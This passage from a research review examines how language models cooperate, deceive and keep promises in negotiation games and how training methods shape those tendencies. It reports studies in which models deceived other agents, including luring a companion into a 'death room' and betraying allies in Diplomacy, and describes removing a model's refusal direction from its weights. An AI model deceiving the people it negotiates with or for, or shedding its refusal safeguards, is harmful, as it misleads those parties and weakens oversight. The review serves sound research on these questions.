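With 20 runs per condition, only the drop to 27% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The saboteur with an assigned victim did lower that party's score, especially when its own preferences matched those of the company and the funder. Two-party talks can't reveal this danger, because isolating a party takes a coalition. But because the prompts assigned the attitudes, the results reflect how well GPT-4 follows a role more than they reflect its own norms. GPT-3.5 failed to turn the same instructions into suitable proposals.

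García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the work with ten other models, including GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They confirmed that larger models generally did better, that most small models couldn't follow the required format, and that prompting a model to reason step by step helped. GPT-4o Mini reached a deal in 30% of runs without step-by-step reasoning and in 70% to 80% with it.

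The study didn't confirm that the talks measure negotiation. When GPT-4o Mini played the company alone, with no messages from anyone, it proposed an acceptable deal in nine of ten runs. With all six parties talking, it did so in eight. The public description of the project contains most of what the company needs to know, including that the environmental group will oppose permanent damage. The other parties don't vote, because the software accepts a deal on behalf of any party whose minimum the deal meets.

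The parties also had little left to negotiate once the company had found an acceptable deal, because 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the base game were efficient. A high success rate therefore mostly shows that one model can guess a compromise. The low success rate with a greedy company probably reflects that company's final proposals more than any breakdown of cooperation among the six parties.

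García and colleagues' test, which checks whether removing the conversation changes the result, would be useful for any group negotiation. *Cooperate to Compete* does better on this test, because a model that couldn't talk while its opponents could won 12.3% of its games, compared with 22.2% for models that could talk.

### What a breach inside a game says about conduct outside it

The rules of Diplomacy allow players to break promises, and experienced players expect it, so a broken promise is closer to a bluff in poker than to a breach of contract. The prompts also encourage betrayal. Duffy and colleagues gave each power the goal of "world domination" and told it to expand aggressively. O'Neill and colleagues told their models that deals were non-binding, and named the action for starting a conversation "collude". A model that breaks a promise under such instructions may be playing its role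 correctly. Because it isn't clear that the norm of keeping promises applied, the model's betrayal rate doesn't measure norm-following in the usual sense.

*When Agents Lie* showed that a model's conduct doesn't carry over reliably even from one game to another, so an estimate from Diplomacy alone would be a weak basis for predicting how a model will treat a supplier.

These breaches are still worth taking seriously. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the game led models to deceive when they would have refused a direct request to do so. The researchers didn't test direct requests, but if they are right, a safety test that only asks a model to deceive somebody will miss this behavior. A user could also describe a real negotiation as a game, and an instruction to get the lowest possible price already resembles an instruction to win.

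Deception is more informative when the game doesn't call for it. In Four Bridges, the informed agent could earn the top score honestly, by warning the others about the death room and getting them to agree that it would have one of the food rooms to itself. Nobody told it to deceive, so its instructions don't excuse a model that sent a companion to the death room. But the model still had a score to maximize, and it may have thought that an honest warning would leave it sharing a food room.

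Casey and colleagues also have some evidence that honesty in their game is connected to honesty more generally. They shifted Qwen3.6-27B's internal states along a direction that other researchers had already linked to honesty, which reduced its deception in the game to 0%. A separate version of the model, trained to prefer honest answers, deceived in 6% of its games. If making a model more honest in general changes how it plays, the game probably measures more than skill at playing it. But the experiment doesn't show that a model that deceives in the game will also deceive elsewhere.

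Keeping a promise in a game like Diplomacy can be stronger evidence about a model's commitment to cooperative norms than breaking one. A model shows some commitment if it keeps its word even though it sees that it could gain by betraying an ally and knows that the rules allow it. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about 90% of its neutrality promises, but a model can do that by leaving its units where they are. The figure would be stronger evidence of commitment if it covered only the turns in which an attack would have benefited the model.

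The most direct test would put the same model through the same negotiation twice, presented once as a game and once as ordinary business, with identical payoffs and equally clear promises. The model could behave better or worse in the business version. Models became less generous when Cook and colleagues disguised a dictator game as a currency trade, so a model that behaves well in a recognizable game may behave worse outside it.

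## What differences between model families show about training

Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama models often behave differently in the same game, possibly because their developers train them differently. Affonso makes the most specific claim about this in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. He suggests that constitutional AI, the method Anthropic uses, gives its models stronger and more consistent tendencies than the reinforcement learning from human feedback that other developers use, but he acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause. Experiments that start from one model and change only its training give better evidence, though few of them measure cooperative norms directly.

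### Constitutional AI and human feedback

Both methods are part of post-training, which turns a base model that predicts text into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better answer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

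Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human comparisons with a written list of principles. The model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human ones in the reinforcement-learning step.

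A written list of principles could plausibly make behavior steadier, because a developer can apply the same list to every model it trains, while human raters change. But the two methods overlap. Anthropic's original version still used human comparisons to make the model helpful, and other developers now also use written rules and feedback from models. Comparing Anthropic's models with other developers' models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of either method.

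### Seven developers are only seven cases

Affonso's evidence for steadiness includes the narrow range of cooperation rates among the larger Claude models and an analysis of how models explain their moves. He converted each of 41,520 written explanations into a list of numbers based on the words it used, then calculated a silhouette score for each model. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model's wording is closer to that of its developer's other models than to that of any other developer's models.

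The Claude models averaged 0.48, while the reported scores for OpenAI's models ranged from −0.54 to −0.68. Across all the developers, the score was 0.001, so knowing a model's developer generally doesn't help predict its wording, except when the developer is Anthropic.

Models that use similar wording can still behave differently. The two Claude Haiku models are in the same cluster as the larger Claude models but cooperated far less, even after allowing for their less cooperative opponents. The Claude models mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models, which could be a habit of expression as much as a motive. For OpenAI's reasoning models, Affonso could analyse only the visible answers, not the private reasoning.

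Haiku is a problem for the hypothesis in another way. Anthropic presumably trained it by much the same method as its larger models. If so, constitutional AI can't be enough on its own to produce a cooperation rate of 70%.

The small number of developers is a more basic limit. If training methods made no difference, Anthropic would still have a one-in-seven chance of being the most cooperative of the seven developers, and a one-in-three chance among the three whose larger models Affonso tested. Testing more Claude models wouldn't change these odds, because they share Anthropic's data, staff and engineering as well as its training method. Developers also differ in the size of their models and in how much they train them to reason. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer or customer gives a model, can add other differences, though Affonso used none.

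In some tests, a model's developer makes little difference to its results. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among five models. The table shows the average percentage of the surplus that each OpenAI and Google model took when it reached a deal.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
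|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 57.7 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 57.6 |

The two models from each company differ by 13 to 21 percentage points, but the companies' averages differ by only 6 points for buyers and 2 for sellers. All four models are from 2025, but the same pattern could easily appear among newer models, because companies sell large and small models for different purposes.

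### The same models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version removes most of these differences. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, made this comparison for 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families. They tested how well each model predicts what people do, not how the model itself would play.

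The human data came from 10,050 decisions in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and two repeated matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the dialogue so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with the choices people made. The model in each pair with the higher correlation won the comparison. Two further datasets covered one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

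| Setting | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons with post-trained models in the first four settings. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models still won about five times as often as post-trained models both when the two got plain text and when they got the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned.

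Which type of model wins depends on whether there is any history to react to. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Price negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias" towards behavior that people endorse over behavior they actually show, such as retaliation and bluffing. But they use "normative" both for conduct that human raters approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, and for the textbook solution of a game, its Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, these are opposites, because the Nash equilibrium is to defect. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28), which isn't evidence of a stronger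 cooperative norm.

The measure also can't show whether post-training makes models more cooperative overall. A correlation doesn't depend on the average level, so a model that rated cooperation 20 percentage points more likely in every situation would get the same score.

### How feedback can change a model's responses

A standard formula shows what reward training does in theory. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, with a parameter β that sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model gives an answer x with probability π₀(x), and the reward for that answer is r(x), the best possible trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

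π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

Suppose the reward for cooperating is 1 higher than the reward for defecting, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4. If the base model cooperated 70% of the time after a partner cooperated and 30% after a partner defected, the trained model would cooperate 95% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second. Training would increase cooperation in both cases but shrink the gap between them from 40 points to about 19.

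On the log-odds scale, however, training has only added 2 to θ, the model's general tendency to follow the norm, and the partner's last move has as large an effect as before. A reward that always favors cooperation by the same amount can therefore make a model look less responsive without changing how it weighs the partner's conduct.

A shift like this can't account for all of the base models' advantage. If a base model's predictions were accurate and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the shift in the example would lower its correlation with human choices from 0.58 to 0.51. In the repeated matrix games, the typical loss from post-training was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on model size, so a general tilt towards cooperation could explain the whole loss there. In price negotiation, the typical loss was between 0.35 and 0.43, so either post-training usually changed how the models respond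 to the history of the negotiation, or the tilt was extreme.

Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, so the comparisons are less independent than their number suggests. But the base models' advantage appeared across all 23 families, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about training. The finding covers only open-weight models, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Post-training also usually combines fine-tuning on examples with feedback training, so these comparisons can't show which of the two causes the difference.

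People can also vary more than copies of a model for reasons other than training. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had 625 copies of Llama 4 play a prisoner's dilemma on the same network as an earlier human experiment. Individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the copies. Post-training may have narrowed the range, but copies of a single model should vary less than hundreds of different people however the developer trained it.

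### Whether fairness comes from pretraining

Even if post-training changes so much, a model's fairness might still come from the human writing it was pretrained on. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, cites an experiment as showing that fairness in language-model bargaining "emerges from pretraining rather than from an explicit guarantee". Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that experiment in *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), for which they built interactive versions of the ultimatum game and an open-ended Nash bargaining game.

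Singh contrasts pretraining with a formal guarantee of fairness, such as a rule built into the software, not with post-training. A model with no built-in fairness rule can still have learned to split evenly from human feedback. To trace fairness to pretraining, an experiment would need to show that base models already divide fairly. Until then, the pretraining claim is a reasonable guess with little evidence for it.

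### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also changed models' training themselves, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in the same price negotiations as their tournament. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller have private price limits, can exchange free-form messages, and have up to ten rounds to agree. In about 35% of the scenarios, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome is no deal.

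The researchers first had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself and fine-tuned the Qwen models to imitate selected transcripts. They then trained the Qwen models by reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the Qwen models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but reversed part of the gain in surplus share.

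The doubled share should be interpreted with care because it only covers negotiations that ended in a deal. Suppose a model's share rises from 20% to 40% while its deal rate falls from 90% to 60%. If failed talks count as zero, its average share rises only from 18% to 24%. Part of the increase can also come from refusing bad deals rather than getting better terms in the same negotiation. Similarly, in the second stage, the model may have conceded more or closed extra deals on poor terms.

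Bergemann and colleagues trace the trade-off to the reward, and their training method shows how this can happen. The model negotiates each scenario eight times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six attempts end in a deal and get a reward of 1, and two end without a deal and get 0, each deal scores +0.58 and each failure −1.73. Training then makes the moves that led to deals more likely and those that led to failure much less likely.

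That is harmless when a good deal exists. But the reward in this experiment didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a loss, so nothing in the training taught the model to walk away when it should, while every scenario with a possible deal taught it to close. Someone who saw only the deal rate could mistake the resulting willingness to agree for a cooperative norm.

The experiment does not show whether training on payoffs makes models less honest, because it measured losses, surplus, deal rates and bargaining style but not whether the models' messages to each other were true. A judge could have checked the messages for false claims about a limit or a rival offer, since the researchers knew each side's true limit and the simulator recorded the models' private reasoning separately. The prompt suggested pressure tactics, and a reward based on deals and prices gives a model no reason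 to avoid lying if lying works.

Earlier work with much smaller models doesn't settle the effect on fairness either. Singh reports that training for a selfish reward made the division of items much less even in a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, but that Chawla and colleagues found in 2023 that it doesn't always have this effect.

### Training a model to cooperate

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training can produce cooperation. Its experiments use the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and then votes. If both teams cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. A team that defects alone gains 6, and the other team loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much, which increases the temptation to defect.

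The researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2, play 10,000 games while explaining its reasoning and trying to persuade its teammates. They kept the cases where it cooperated and gave reasons based on the welfare of everyone involved, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on those cases. They call the resulting model a seed agent.

Teams of five ordinary Qwen models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2%, in scenarios that were not part of the training. Applying the same method to Llama 3.1 8B raised cooperation among ordinary Llama models from 62.7% to 97.0%, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

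Some of the increase comes from the seed's own vote. If the ordinary members voted independently, a team rate of 24.8% would mean that each voted to cooperate about 36% of the time. Replacing one with a member who always votes to cooperate would raise the team's rate to about 45% even if nobody changed their mind. The remaining 17 points would then be due to persuasion, although members who have just talked to each other don't vote independently.

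Hsing and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of persuasion by limiting the seeds to bare statements of how they would vote. In teams with one seed, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. With four seeds, it fell from 98% to 50%, even though four votes out of five are enough to make the team cooperate. The restricted seeds probably voted to defect some of the time. If so, the restriction changed their own behavior as well as what their teammates heard, and the test can't show how much persuasion contributed.

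The fine-tuning also carried over to a very different setting, a simulated world called Sugarscape where agents need both sugar and spice to survive and have to trade for whichever they lack. After agreeing on a trade, each agent decides whether to deliver what it promised. The researchers ran one population of 100 fine-tuned agents and one of 100 ordinary Qwen agents, and told both to exploit others. In the fine-tuned population, 91.5% of interactions ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% in the ordinary one.

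This is good evidence that training on one kind of cooperation can affect other kinds, including keeping a bargain. A drawback is that the fine-tuned agents apparently didn't follow their instructions. That is welcome when the instruction is to exploit people, but a business would also want to know whether the agents had become worse at following ordinary instructions. The fine-tuned agents also traded only with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do against agents that take the goods and don't pay.

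The researchers removed training examples that relied on retaliation or on the expected results of cooperating. The seeds therefore learned to cooperate whatever the other side does. Reciprocity also requires withdrawing cooperation from a side that cheats, and a developer who wanted a model to do that would have to choose different examples.

A prompt can sometimes do as much as fine-tuning. When placed among four ordinary Qwen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro with instructions to cooperate was more effective than the seed, while Kimi K2 with such instructions was less effective. Changing the prompt might therefore remove a difference between two developers' models, even if training caused it.

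### Removing refusals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training might affect how the models negotiate. Other people have released versions of open models that don't refuse, usually made by finding the direction in the model's internal states linked to refusing and removing it from the weights. The rest of the post-training stays in place.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested both original and altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in a networked prisoner's dilemma, where each agent played with its four neighbors. Two neighbors who cooperated earned 7 each, an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 10, and every other result earned nothing. Cooperation over time differed systematically between the altered models and the originals, which the researchers took as a sign that alignment affects collective behavior.

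A more cautious reading is that the alteration changed something relevant to the game. Removing a direction from the weights can damage other abilities, and a model that misreads payoffs will also play differently. The altered 70B model was also compressed, which may have contributed. Removing a random direction of the same size would be a useful control. If that changed cooperation just as much, the loss of refusals would not explain the effect.

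### Reasoning training

Training models to reason at length might make them more selfish, because it rewards them for finding the answer that scores best. Two 2025 papers, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reported that reasoning models contributed less in group games than models without such training. This could be because they calculate only a single turn's payoff, a habit that *SODE* described.

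Affonso's data don't show the same effect. Turning on extended thinking barely changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But this tests the effect of using reasoning more than the effect of being trained to reason, because a model trained with rewards to reason keeps whatever else it learned when a user turns reasoning off.

In his data, the comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closest to testing the effect of training, because both started from the same base model. R1, which went through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, cooperated in 36.6% of rounds, and V3 in 31.0%. The difference is small, the two models may not have faced the same mix of opponents, and the rest of their post-training wasn't identical. But the difference is in the opposite direction from the 2025 results.

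Stronger reasoning seems to help a model get more for itself in bargaining without making all models bargain alike. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the reasoning model o3 took the largest share of the surplus and also closed the most deals in each role. When o3 was the buyer and no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 still sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of cases. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before answering, was the weakest buyer. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested frontier models in three multi-turn bargaining games, and its results also cast doubt on the idea that better general reasoning leads models to the same rational strategy.

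The effect of reasoning training therefore probably depends on the game. In a public goods game, a model that calculates well will work out that contributing costs it money. In a repeated game, it may also work out that defecting loses it the other side's cooperation.

### Recognising a norm and being willing to follow it

All of these explanations treat a low cooperation rate as a sign that a model is less willing to cooperate. It may instead have failed to recognise what the situation called for. Let *r* be the share of cases in which a model recognises that a norm applies, *w* the share of those in which it follows the norm, and *b* the share of the remaining cases in which it happens to comply anyway. The observed rate is

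*rw* + (1 − *r*)*b*

A model with *r* = 0.9, *w* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1 follows the norm 73% of the time. That rate would fall to 45% if the model recognised the norm in only half of the cases, or if recognition stayed at 0.9 and willingness dropped to 0.49. Training could change either one, and we can't tell from the rate alone which it changed.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models work out a norm that nobody has told them. A model controls a newcomer in a small simulated community, such as a café or a clothing store, where everyone else follows a hidden rule. The rule might ban one of the exits, require customers to queue in a zigzag or fix the order in which they take seats. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from its training.

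The newcomer has 200 steps to watch the others and run its own errands. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. After those 200 steps, the model has to carry out new errands using only its final written belief about the rule. The researchers designed these errands so that the shortest route always breaks the rule. The model succeeds if it finishes both parts of the errand without breaking the rule.

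The best of the seven language models succeeded in 55.3% of the test episodes. The seven included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the limit applies to recent systems, not only small ones. However, the measure is strict. A model that followed the rule on 95% of occasions would succeed in only 54% of episodes with twelve such occasions.

The models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving an X, but they learned little from watching others obey or get punished. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain these failures, because following the rule usually requires no more than a detour from the newcomer, and each violation brings a penalty. To check, the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the rule at the start in one version. Comparing this with the version where the same model had to infer the rule separates failures to understand the rule from failures to comply with it.

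Models improved only a little when they were trained to predict which actions the rule allowed, both for themselves and for others. They still made little use of other agents' behavior, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not be enough to teach them to use it.

NormGym's rules differ from the norms in most bargaining experiments, such as sharing fairly and keeping promises, which every current model has encountered in training. A model that keeps the whole pot in a dictator game has therefore learned about fairness but may fail to recognise that the norm applies. When Cook and colleagues described a dictator game as a currency trade, models stopped sharing. The models in *When Agents Lie* may have differed in whether they interpreted a public announcement as a promise. CoopEval's instruction to maximise points could have led models in that study to conclude that no cooperative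 norm applied.

Some of the variation between families may therefore come from how they interpret a situation. A researcher could test this by telling every model that an announcement counts as a promise and seeing whether the gap between families closes. The wording would matter, because "this counts as a promise" supplies an interpretation, while "keep your promise" gives an order. A model that changes its behavior only after the order may already have understood the norm.

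### Ranking the causal claims

The table ranks the claims from best to worst supported. It gives most weight to experiments that changed the training but kept the starting model the same, and then to whether the researchers measured cooperative conduct itself.

| Causal claim | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on cooperative examples increases cooperation | The same recipe worked on Qwen and Llama, and the Qwen version carried over to trading | Small models, and the role of persuasion is unclear |
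| Post-training changes how models respond to the history of a negotiation | 120 pairs of models from 23 families | Measures predictions of human choices, not the models' own conduct |
| Training on bargaining results trades surplus against agreement | Two sizes of Qwen3, each tested after both stages of training | One family, one training opponent and no measure of honesty |
| Refusal training affects cooperation | Two Llama models and their altered versions | The alteration may have damaged other abilities |
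| Reasoning training reduces cooperation | Comparisons between models, with conflicting results | The models usually differ in other ways too |
| Constitutional AI makes cooperation steadier | One developer compared with six others | Can't be separated from anything else specific to Anthropic |
| Bargaining fairness comes from pretraining | A second-hand summary of one experiment | Needs a comparison with base models |

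The first three claims are about what training can do. They don't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than GPT-5.4 in Affonso's games, because neither company has published enough about its training to show which of these effects was responsible. Constitutional AI could still be the reason. It ranks low in the table because no one has run a suitable experiment, and no result so far counts strongly against it.
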